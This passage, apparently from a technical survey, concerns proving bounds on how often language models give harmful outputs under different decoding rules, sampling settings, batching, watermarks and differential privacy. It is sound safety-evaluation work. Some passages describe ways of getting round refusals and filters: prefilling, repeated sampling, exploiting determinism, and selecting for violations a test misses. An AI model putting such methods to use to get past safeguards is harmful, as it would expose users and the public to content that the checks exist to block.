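1. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and compute the average difference between the internal values that the two groups produce.
2. They score each open branch by its probability and by how far its internal values point in the harmful direction.
3. They expand the branch with the highest score. When an unfinished response already fails the test, they add its probability to the lower bound and stop extending it.

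The score in step 2 is a heuristic and can be wrong. A bad score makes the search find fewer violations, but the probabilities of the violations it finds can't add up to more than the true total.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for software to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three tools. Sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses at any setting.

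| Temperature | Proven lower bound, top-k 10 | Proven lower bound, top-k 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.4 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.6 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.0 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each bound applies only at its own settings, and the bounds span about 20 orders of magnitude. They don't show exactly how the true probability changes with temperature. With k = 10, the bound is lower at temperature 0.8 than at 0.6, which may only mean that the search found fewer of the violations.

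These bounds prove that a violation is possible, but they give little information about how common violations are. At temperature 1.0 with k = 20, the upper end of the confidence interval from sampling is 9.2%, about two million times the proven lower bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with the same budget per prompt. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four combinations of task and model, by 47 to 20 in the most lopsided one. However, Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the rival method, and they counted a prompt as risky only if the probability of a violation exceeded 10%. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations. At its usual tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would generally leave a violation with a probability of 10⁻⁸ inside an open branch.

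### Model checkers and the probability they leave out

Model checking is an older method from software engineering. A program represents a system as a set of states with probabilities for moving between them, then calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state. For a language model, each state is the text so far.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool for proving probability bounds under a specific decoding rule. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never more than k tokens. All other tokens lead to a single end state that the tool doesn't explore.

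With α = 0.9 and k = 5, Gemma-2B had a 6% probability of continuing "Lolita, light of my life," with text close to Nabokov's next words within five tokens. The probability was 33% for the larger Gemma-7B. The tool reports these probabilities as exact. They are exact for the truncated process but only lower bounds for the models' raw distributions.

In another test, the researchers used α = 0.8 to measure how often Gemma-2B continues "The player won because" with male terms, and got 0.2%. Over five tokens, the kept branches may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability. The true figure could therefore be far higher than 0.2%, because up to 67% of the probability may be unexplored, or even more if the limit of k tokens takes effect first.

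The tool doesn't rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1, so the truncated process also differs from ordinary top-p or top-k sampling. But it allows the same responses as sampling with both cut-offs, so a result of exactly zero shows that the violation is impossible under that decoding rule up to the length checked, even though it proves almost nothing about plain sampling.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use the same truncation but label the leftover probability "unknown". They tested four models on 100 harmful requests. No model gave a harmful response under greedy decoding, but harmful branches in the truncated trees held between 0.4% and 21.1% of the probability, depending on the model. Those figures are lower bounds for short continuations, and they rely on another model's judgment of what is harmful.

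Spieker and colleagues use the leftover probability to derive a second bound. If the explored outputs with a desirable property have total probability P, the true probability of that property is between P and P plus the leftover probability. For the best-trained version of their manufacturing model, this puts the chance of a complete, well-formed plan between 97.4% and 100%. The theorem holds at any fixed temperature, though each temperature needs its own tree.

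They used it to look for a safe range of temperatures. For two well-trained versions of the model, at every temperature tested up to 1.0, they could prove for at least 97% of parts that the model produces a correctly ordered plan with a probability of 90% or more. At 1.3 that share dropped sharply. At a higher temperature, more probability falls below the cut-off for exploration, so the proof may fail even where the model still orders steps correctly.

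The tree can also be used to predict the results of sampling without running the model again. It gives the probability of drawing a good plan for each part, and the at-least-one formula converts this into the probability of finding one in any number of draws. For the version trained on only 1% of the data, greedy decoding finds the reference plan for 47% of parts. The prediction for ten draws is 56% at temperature 0.5 but only 20% at temperature 1.0. A system would need to recognize the reference plan among the ten draws to benefit, so 56% is an upper limit on what selection could achieve. The prediction may also be too low, because the explored tree leaves out some good plans.

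When the tree contains a violation, the program can report the most probable one. For the same poorly trained version, that violation was a plan that starts with a finishing operation. The plan has a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding never produces it.

Removing the randomness also avoids the tree. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, fixed the random seed so that a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. They could then check its choices in simulated tasks, such as driving a taxi without running out of fuel. The results are exact for that seed, but another seed could produce different choices. The software they used didn't provide next-token probabilities, which they would have needed to cover random sampling.

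### Why flat distributions and long responses cost more

BEAVER needs one forward pass for each unfinished response with a probability above ε. At any length there are fewer than 1/ε of these, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For 32-token responses and ε = 0.001, the total is therefore below 32,000. The measured averages were about 1,100 for code and 540 for toxicity.

The program can reach the tolerance without producing useful bounds, because thousands of open branches can each fall below the tolerance and still add up to most of the probability. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at every step of a 32-token response. After 1,023 forward passes, every open branch has a probability below 0.001 and the program stops. It has not finished any responses, so its bounds are still 0 and 1. A full proof would take about 4.3 billion passes.

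If one token has a probability of 99% at every step instead, 32 passes are enough to account for a 32-token response with a probability of 72%. At temperature 2, if each step has only one alternative token, the top token's probability falls to 90.9% and the response's probability falls to 4.7%. Probability also falls with length. At temperature 1, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of about 0.004%.

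Wadhwa and colleagues measured how the gap shrinks with more computation. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on the code task.

| Tolerance | Passes per prompt | Average gap | Undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

With 28 times as many passes, the gap fell by only about 60%. If it kept shrinking at that rate, reaching an average gap of 0.001 would take hundreds of billions of passes per prompt. This crude extrapolation suggests that these methods can't yet prove that violations are rare when a prompt has many plausible responses. The gap is much easier to narrow when answers are short and predictable. On the privacy task, the average gap was at most 0.043 after 15 to 26 passes.

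Refusals can also be hard to certify as safe, because a model can word them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models on the toxicity task. They could not enumerate the models' long reasoning before each answer, so they sampled 50 reasoning traces for each of ten prompts and bounded only the answers. For one model, 301 traces ended in a refusal. Of the answers that followed, they could certify only one as safe and certified nine as risky. Most of the rest stayed undecided because each wording of the refusal had a probability below the tolerance.

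### What the proof takes from the test

A proof about violations applies to whatever the test counts as a violation. The toxicity classifier gives each response a score, and the researchers normally count 0.5 or more as toxic. When they varied this threshold in an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, the number of prompts certified as risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 at a threshold of 0.4 to 201 at 0.8, with each proof valid for its own threshold.

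The choice of test can matter more than any setting of the decoding rule. Spieker and colleagues also checked a model that writes chemical structures as text. Across the 90 prompts for which the explored tree contained at least one valid molecule, complete strings had an average probability of 24.8% and chemically valid ones 8.4%. A guarantee about complete output would therefore have covered about three times as much probability as one about valid molecules.

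Simple tests can flag acceptable responses and miss bad ones. In the Wi-Fi experiment, Nazeri and colleagues list as harmful a response that warns that hacking is illegal and then names Scapy, a general-purpose networking library. A detailed hacking guide that named none of the three tools would have passed. BEAVER's code test checks for 26 text patterns and 38 syntax patterns, so an insecure line that matches none of them passes. BEAVER also treats a response cut off at 32 tokens as complete, which makes the length limit part of the test.

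A better test can't remove this dependence entirely. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that no program can decide in general whether code is secure, so every evaluation must use a substitute that a program can decide. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers limiting the length of responses. The set of forbidden responses is then finite, so a perfect test exists in principle, if only as a very long list. But when the policy is undecidable, no general procedure can produce that test from the length limit.

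## Who sets the decoding rule, and whether it stays the same

A test result or proof for one decoding rule is useful only if the model people use follows that rule. The provider of a hosted model can fix the settings or let customers choose them. When the weights are public, whoever runs the model chooses the settings.

### When the provider fixes the settings

Anthropic has removed customers' control over sampling settings in steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025, it began rejecting requests that set both temperature and top-p, though customers could still set either one alone. Its largest models have accepted neither since Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to Anthropic, requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything except the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to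 omit all three.

OpenAI ties its restriction to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to its *Using GPT-5.2*, temperature and top-p are available only when the effort is "none". *Using GPT-6* gives the same condition, but two of the GPT-6 models don't offer that effort level.

| Model | Temperature and truncation settings |
|---|---|
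| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Default values only |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Callers must leave them out |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |

Both companies present these restrictions to developers as compatibility changes, because code that still sends the settings can fail. They don't explain the restrictions in that advice, so we can't assume that safety was the motive. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer suggested that a reasoning model doesn't need a temperature setting. Others replied that the setting would still matter because such a model also samples its tokens.

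The fixed value appears to be 1. According to the error message in that thread, GPT-5 supports only the default temperature of 1, and a GPT-5 response in Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's reasoning models lists both temperature and top-p as 1.0. La Rosa found 1.0 as the default in Anthropic's documentation too. If those values are in force, the restriction keeps users close to plain sampling, since they can neither raise the temperature to 2 nor choose greedy decoding.

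Even when the temperature is fixed, users can choose how many samples to draw. If a violation has a 0.1% probability per draw, someone who sends the prompt 5,000 times will almost certainly see it at least once.

Customers still control other parts of the decoding rule. In GPT-5.2, OpenAI lets them attach a grammar to a tool, and the model's input to that tool must then match the grammar. A grammar can greatly raise the probability of an output it allows, as the example with five binary digits showed. A violation rate measured without a grammar therefore may not hold for a request with one.

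Some of the other restrictions may matter more to an attacker than the one on temperature. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects "prefilling", in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's response. With prefilling, a caller could supply the first digit of the driving test price to the unlearned model, which rarely began the price but usually continued it correctly, instead of waiting for the model to sample that digit. OpenAI also withholds token probabilities whenever it withholds control of temperature. Outsiders then have to estimate a violation's probability by sampling, because they can't calculate bounds on it from a tree of responses.

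### When the customer or user decides

Other services leave more of the choice to the customer. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a temperature setting, a seed for the random numbers, and penalties that make a token less likely if it has already appeared. Unlike temperature, these penalties can change the ranking of tokens. If the software subtracts a penalty of 1.9 from a token's logit, the token's odds fall by a factor of about 6.7, which can change the output even under greedy decoding.

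A provider that accepts a range of settings has to test inside the range as well as at its ends, because the violation rate can peak in between, as in the example with junk tokens.

When a model's weights are public, recommended settings are only advice. Alibaba warns against greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode, but users can still choose it. Users can also leave out protections that are part of the decoding rule, such as the refusal gate.

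| Who can control it | Provider fixes settings | Customer chooses | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | Provider | Customer, within limits | User |
| Opening words of the response | Provider, on recent Claude models | Depends on the service | User |
| Number of draws | User, within usage limits | User, within usage limits | User |

### When the request doesn't determine the rule

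A setting included in a request can have no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and the request still succeeds. A tester who sent temperature 0 through OpenRouter could therefore publish results from default sampling as a test of greedy decoding. Anthropic's own interface would have returned an error, which is harder to misread.

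The model that answers can also differ from the one in the request. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic offers an optional setting that sends some declined requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. Suppose the first model produces a violation with probability v₁ and declines with probability r, and the second produces a violation with probability v₂ on the requests it receives. The chance that the user gets a violation is then

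v₁ + r × v₂.

If v₁ is 0.1%, r is 50% and v₂ is 1%, the total is 0.6%, six times the rate for the first model alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test with the option off doesn't cover a customer who turns it on.

Fixing the seed may not make a model's output repeatable. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is the same, and says it doesn't guarantee deterministic output.

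### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

Greedy decoding draws nothing at random, yet identical requests at temperature 0 can produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a very large number of additions to compute each logit.

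The calculations that produce a model's logits generally don't depend on which part finishes first. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the processor runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

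A model's numerical results depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, the software can give each processor core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and combine them afterwards, which changes the order of the additions. In one demonstration, researchers multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. The inputs were as large as 1,000, so this difference was less than a millionth of the total size of the numbers being added.

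The number of other people using the server affects the logits. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't control or see what others send. The effect isn't specific to graphics processors.

Such differences are usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, greedy decoding picks "eggs". A tiny change in the arithmetic can reverse their order, and everything after that word may then differ.

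Sampling is less sensitive to a near tie than greedy decoding is. In the recipe example, the change moves each word's probability by 0.1 percentage points. More generally, if a different batch moves the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of at most δ at each step, it changes the violation rate for responses of up to L tokens by at most L × δ. With δ = 0.001 and 100 tokens, that is at most 10 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the same change at one step can move the violation rate for a prompt from 0% to 100%.

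The remedy is to write each calculation to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab calls such calculations batch-invariant and describes how to build them for the three operations in the network that involve long sums. Batch-invariant calculations can be slower, particularly for small batches, because the software can no longer use the fastest way to divide the work.

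### How much the variation affects results

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and the gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%. None of the five models consistently gave the same outputs or accuracy.

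Monteuuis and colleagues saw similar variation in wording when they tested Claude models at temperature 0. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so the effect on a safety guarantee depends on how often the variation changes a refusal into an answer. Larsen found that refusal decisions sometimes flipped at temperature 0, but didn't isolate the effect of batching.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar tested that effect by running the same prompts alone and in batches. In the first test, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on ordinary capability questions. This suggested that batching was especially likely to disturb refusals.

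Most of the difference disappeared on closer inspection. Of 63 responses that automatic scoring flagged as possible changes, 17 showed a real change in behavior and 46 were scoring errors, which brought the corrected rate to 0.16%. In an extension to 15 models, safety labels also showed no general tendency to change more often than capability labels. Labels changed more often in models whose outputs varied more, with a correlation of 0.91, but with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from 0.65 to 0.97.

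Kadadekar also tested whether batching caused the changes. On 55 cases chosen because their scores had changed before, the standard version of vLLM reproduced 22 changes (40%), and vLLM with its batch-invariant option on reproduced none. The 40% rate applies only to these preselected cases, but the drop to zero is strong evidence that batching caused the changes.

Another test varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect. But it could detect only shifts of about 4.7 percentage points or more, nearly 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16%, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as that rate.

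A change in one response out of 600 makes little difference to a benchmark average, but it matters much more to a guarantee that a model never answers a certain prompt. Suppose a prompt passes a test with greedy decoding on an idle server but fails in 0.16% of batches in normal use. If each retry is processed in a new, independent batch, a user who tries 1,000 times has an 80% chance of getting at least one violation.

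### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab holds that science depends on reproducible results, and treats the variation as a fault that engineers can fix. Joshi and colleagues argue instead that a language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and that reducing it to one fixed response per prompt hides what a tester most needs to know.

They report that tests using a single deterministic response underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail. Some abilities emerge clearly under sampling as models grow but don't appear under greedy decoding. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning lose accuracy when every line is the same. They also report that rare dangerous responses appear only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts.

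The safety finding agrees with Angell and colleagues, who saw harmful responses to many more queries over 10,000 draws than under greedy decoding. This is a good argument against relying on greedy tests, but not against batch-invariant computation, because a batch-invariant server can still sample at temperature 1. With 1,000 different seeds, it can produce up to 1,000 different responses, and each can be reproduced from its seed.

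Joshi and colleagues themselves separate deliberate randomness in sampling from accidental variation in the arithmetic. They also distinguish three kinds of stability:

- Bitwise determinism means that the same request always gives exactly the same output.
- Distributional reproducibility means that the probabilities of different outputs stay the same, even though individual draws differ.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or the outcome stays the same, even if the wording changes.

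They want developers to prioritize the second and third kinds of reproducibility. A limit on per-draw probability needs distributional reproducibility, because the probability would otherwise depend on how busy the server is. But computation that is fixed to the last bit also fixes the probabilities, so a developer who achieves the first kind also gets the second. The practical objection to the first kind is that batch-invariant systems are noticeably slower.

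They also object that a deterministic system makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. Under greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, a prompt that produces a violation once will produce it every time. This helps an attacker, but only a little if a few retries under sampling would produce the violation anyway. Determinism also helps the developer, who can reproduce the failure and check whether a fix works.

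### Speeding up generation without changing the probabilities

To save time, providers can also change how they produce tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting drafted tokens determines whether this changes the violation rate.

Let p(v) be the probability that token v should have under the large model and its settings, and q(v) its probability under the draft model. The exact method accepts a drafted token with probability

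min(1, p(v)/q(v)).

If speculative decoding rejects a token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the target and draft models give to token v. This favors tokens the draft model proposes too rarely.

The chance of drafting and accepting token v is q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)), which is the smaller of p(v) and q(v). The total chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p(v) − q(v)) over all tokens, so replacements add exactly max(0, p(v) − q(v)) to the probability of v. The two parts add up to p(v), so the draft model affects the speed but not the output distribution.

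Suppose the large model gives a violating token a probability of 0.1% and a safe token 99.9%, while a poorly trained draft model gives them 10% and 90%. The draft model proposes the violation 10% of the time. The check accepts it with probability 0.001/0.1, or 1%, and otherwise the safe token replaces it. The violation therefore appears 0.1% of the time, the same rate as in the large model.

Lossy versions accept more drafts to save more time. If the rule in this example multiplied the acceptance probability by ten, the violation would appear 1% of the time. The user would see the same model name and temperature, but the draft model's weaker safety training would affect the output. Even the exact method is exact only in ideal arithmetic. Checking several tokens at once can change the order of additions, as a different batch size does, so a different token could be chosen when two are nearly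 tied.

### How watermarks change the draw

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets software recognize a model's output. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adding one to Claude's output worldwide to comply with European rules on labeling AI-generated content. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that influences which tokens the model picks and adds no hidden characters.

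As Raschka explains, the software combines a secret key with the most recent tokens to produce a seed. The seed determines a random-looking score for each candidate next token, and sampling favors candidates with high scores. Over many tokens, high scores come up more often than they would by chance, and anyone with the key can detect this.

A simplified scheme shows the effect on probabilities. Give each token a score s(v) of 0 or 1, draw two tokens from the model's distribution, and keep the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. This is best-of-2 selection applied to a single token. If G is the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1, the new probability of v is

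p(v) × (1 + s(v) − G).

The table applies this to a violating token with a probability of 0.1% and a safe token with 99.9%.

| Score of violating token | Score of safe token | Violation on one draw | At least one in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 0 or 1 | the same | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The middle row is twice as likely as each of the others. Averaged over all possible keys, the probability on one draw is exactly 0.1%, so the scheme doesn't change the distribution in that sense. But a provider uses a particular key, so the same prompt gives the same scores each time. For any one prompt, the violation could be twice as likely as without the watermark, or a thousand times less likely. Because the draws share scores, the average chance of at least one violation in 1,000 draws falls from 63% to 53%.

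Some other watermarks change the average too. Suppose the software adds 2 to the logit of every token with a score of 1. The violation's probability is then 0.73% when only the violating token has that score and 0.01% when only the safe one does. The average over keys is about 0.24%, more than double the original rate.

According to Android Authority, Anthropic has confirmed that the watermark is weaker in factual passages, where few alternatives are acceptable. For instance, only "Mathematica" correctly follows "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous work. The simplified scheme is also weaker in such passages, because it hardly changes the probability of a token that is already 99.9% likely. It can still double the probability of a rare alternative, so rare responses can be affected even where the watermark is weak.

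A provider can also add a watermark after a model has been tested. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms. Opus 4.7 had been out for about seven months by then. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts sampling settings, but its text may not carry the watermark if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Tests of Sonnet 4.6 at the default temperature and at 0.5 could therefore differ in watermarking as well as temperature.

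### Reporting what was tested

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact system that will serve users, with the same batch settings, and running capability questions alongside them to see whether a change is specific to safety. Kadadekar also advises reporting rare individual flips separately from the average, which can stay level even when responses to some prompts change from safe to unsafe.

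Atıl and colleagues propose two measures of consistency over N runs: how often all N outputs match word for word, and how often the answers extracted from them match. The second is more informative for refusals because it ignores changes in wording that don't affect the answer. Violations still need to be counted separately, because a model that gives the same harmful output word for word every time would score perfectly on both measures.

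Outside testers can report the settings they sent, the number of attempts per prompt, and whether one violation was enough to count. On a hosted service, they often can't confirm which settings were applied, whether the provider changed its software during the test, or whether the provider generated several responses and returned only one. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes to its systems. In Microsoft's sample responses, that field has a value for the older o1 model but is empty for GPT-5. A tester who receives an empty field can record the date of each request and repeat part of the test later, but matching results wouldn't rule out small changes.

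## Whether a guarantee can hold for every decoding rule

Users of a hosted model often can't confirm which decoding rule it follows, and anyone with public weights can choose any rule. A guarantee that held under every rule would solve both problems, but a short argument seems to exclude it:

1. A behavioral guarantee limits how often a model's responses are violations.
2. Responses depend on the decoding rule as well as the weights.
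3. For any weights and any text, some decoding rule produces that text.
4. Therefore, whatever the weights, some rule produces a violation every time. The only limit that holds under all rules is 100%, which is useless.

The third premise depends on what counts as a decoding rule. If any procedure that takes next-token probabilities and returns a response counts, then so does a program that ignores the probabilities and prints fixed instructions for a weapon. That program produces a violation every time, even if the model's weights are random.

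Infinite temperature, a less contrived case, makes every token equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each 50-token text then has a probability of about 10⁻²²⁵. Every violation of that length is possible, but its probability is the same for every model with that vocabulary.

No sharp line separates rules like the printing program and random typing from ordinary decoding rules. Suppose a rule's settings include a list of numbers, and at each step the rule picks the token whose rank matches the next number. A list of ones gives greedy decoding, while other lists can produce any text. This complicates the objection that the harm in these cases doesn't come from the model, since the printing program's author wrote the instructions and random typing needs no training.

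The lower a text's probability under the model, the more of it the decoding rule has to supply. Forcing a model to write a text with raw probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is the logarithm of the density ratio. For a 50-token passage with a probability of 0.1%, that is about 10 bits. The same passage would take 748 bits if each token were drawn uniformly at random, so the model's weights supply the other 738.

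Most of those 738 bits reflect general knowledge of language, not of the passage. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison of books, the most predictable unseen passage had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, or 70 bits. Relative to that baseline, the weights supply about 60 extra bits.

### Comparing the model with a reference

A guarantee can therefore limit how much more likely a violation is than with a reference model under the same decoding rule. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, discuss a prompt with the instruction "print the following text" followed by a protected work. Even a model that never saw the work in training would copy it. They consider this acceptable and compare it to pasting the text into a word processor, which would not make the software responsible. The same reasoning covers the printing program, which ignores the model's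 weights and so produces the same output with either model.

The choice of reference model determines what the guarantee means. For copied text or private data, the obvious reference is a model trained without that material, which unlearning tests also use. The choice is harder for weapon instructions, because a reference that can't answer chemistry questions would make a chemistry tutor look dangerous, while one that already gives the instructions would hide the danger of a model that gives them too.

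*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates memorization of a particular dataset from general knowledge by using a large model trained on the full data distribution as a reference. It estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. No decoding rule can extract more information about the training data than the weights hold, so this capacity is an upper limit for every rule. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, the limit is about 675 megabytes. Hundreds of novels would fit within that limit, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular novel is safe from extraction.

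### A guarantee on the weights

Differential privacy gives a relative guarantee that holds under every decoding rule. The developer limits each example's influence and adds random noise during training, so that the process would be almost as likely to produce the same weights without any one example.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a Google model with 1 billion parameters this way from the start. Their guarantee covers each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a privacy parameter of 2.0, which allows a factor of e² or about 7.4. For any outcome, such as a response that contains a certain passage,

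P(outcome, trained with the sequence) ≤ 7.4 × P(outcome, trained without it) + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee covers every decoding rule because of a property called post-processing. For any given weights, a rule produces the outcome with the same probability whether or not the sequence was in the training data. Removing the sequence changes only how likely training is to produce those weights. Apart from the small added term, that likelihood changes by a factor of at most 7.4, so the probability of the outcome also changes by at most that factor. The guarantee holds at any temperature, over any number of draws, and even for someone who inspects the weights directly.

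The short argument therefore doesn't apply to relative guarantees. The printing program satisfies the inequality because it prints its text with probability 1 in both cases.

Sinha and colleagues tested their differentially private model on roughly a million training samples and found no memorized text, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorized some. But their model correctly answered only 51.8% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy. A recent Gemma model of the same size scored 71.3%, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 51.1%.

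The guarantee also weakens when text is repeated. A document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture. Under the standard rule for groups, seven copies of a sequence raise the factor from 7.4 to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. The model would still be very unlikely to produce a long passage, but the probability of producing a phone number it would otherwise guess once in ten million attempts could rise to as much as 12%.

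Knowledge that many documents share has no such protection. If a model can learn to describe a weapon from hundreds of sources, removing one sequence makes little difference, and violations can be common with or without it. The probabilities are also taken over the randomness of training, so they describe the training process, not the particular weights it produced.

### Carrying a bound from one rule to another

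A developer who wants to limit violations of any kind can settle for a guarantee that covers some decoding rules but not all. Suppose violations have a total probability of at most ε under the raw distribution, and another rule never makes a response more than M times as likely. Adding up over all violations gives

P(violation under the new rule) ≤ M × P(violation under the raw distribution) ≤ Mε.

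The same reasoning appears in a proposal for safer AI agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the highest-rated fraction of the actions in a trusted distribution. If the fraction is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

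*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Anyone with a language model's weights can compute its raw distribution, but ε still has to come from testing or proof.

M is an upper bound on the factor by which a decoding rule multiplies the probability of any output, compared with sampling directly from the model. For best-of-n selection, M is n. Nucleus sampling with threshold p multiplies each token's probability by at most 1/p, so M is p^(−L) for an output of L tokens.

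| Response length | Top-p 0.99 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.7 | 13 | 194 |
| 200 tokens | 7.5 | 29,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 1,000 tokens | 23,000 | 1.9 × 10²² | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |

A guarantee of at most a 1% violation rate for 200-token responses at top-p 0.95 requires a raw rate of at most about one in 2.9 million. The actual ratio is usually much smaller than M, because the kept tokens often have a total probability well above 0.95. If that total averages 98%, the ratio over 200 tokens is about 57. A developer could track this ratio during generation and turn off truncation before it passes a chosen limit. That limit would then be M for responses of any length.

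The other common rules have much weaker limits. The table shows the largest factor by which one step can multiply a token's probability, for any model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Decoding rule | Largest ratio for one token |
|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 159 |
| Top-k 20 | 5,000 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Greedy decoding | 100,000 |
| Temperature 2 | no limit |

The limits for top-k and greedy decoding come from a model that assigns almost equal probability to every token. Twenty tokens then hold only 0.02% of the probability, and top-k 20 raises their share to 100%. Real models are rarely so uncertain, but a limit for all models has to cover this case, and the factors by which probability increases at each token multiply over the length of a response.

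No single value of M covers all models at temperatures above 1, because the ratio grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. If only two tokens are possible, temperature 2 makes a one-in-a-million token about a thousand times as likely, and a one-in-a-trillion token about a million times as likely.

Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one response, so its density ratio is 1 divided by that response's raw probability. This ratio can be very large for long responses, but a bound on the raw distribution can still be useful when answers are short. Suppose the total probability of violations is at most one in a million, and the greedy response is a single word with a probability of 30%. That response can't be a violation, because it is more probable than all the violations combined.

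The guarantee doesn't transfer in reverse, from top-p sampling to plain sampling. A violation can have zero probability under top-p sampling and a positive probability under plain sampling, so no multiple of the top-p bound is guaranteed to hold for plain sampling.

### Checks on the finished response

If a system tests each response after generation and returns only those that pass, it never returns one that fails the test, whether the text came from greedy decoding, random typing or any other source. This guarantee is absolute and holds for every decoding rule, but it covers only what the test detects.

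*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) points out that a filter that blocks exact copies of training text still lets through near-copies, even those that reveal the same information.

A test that misses some violations cannot bound the violation rate for every decoding rule, because a rule can favor the outputs the test misses. For example, if 0.1% of a model's outputs are missed violations, best-of-1,000 selection can raise that rate to 63% when the scoring function ranks them first.

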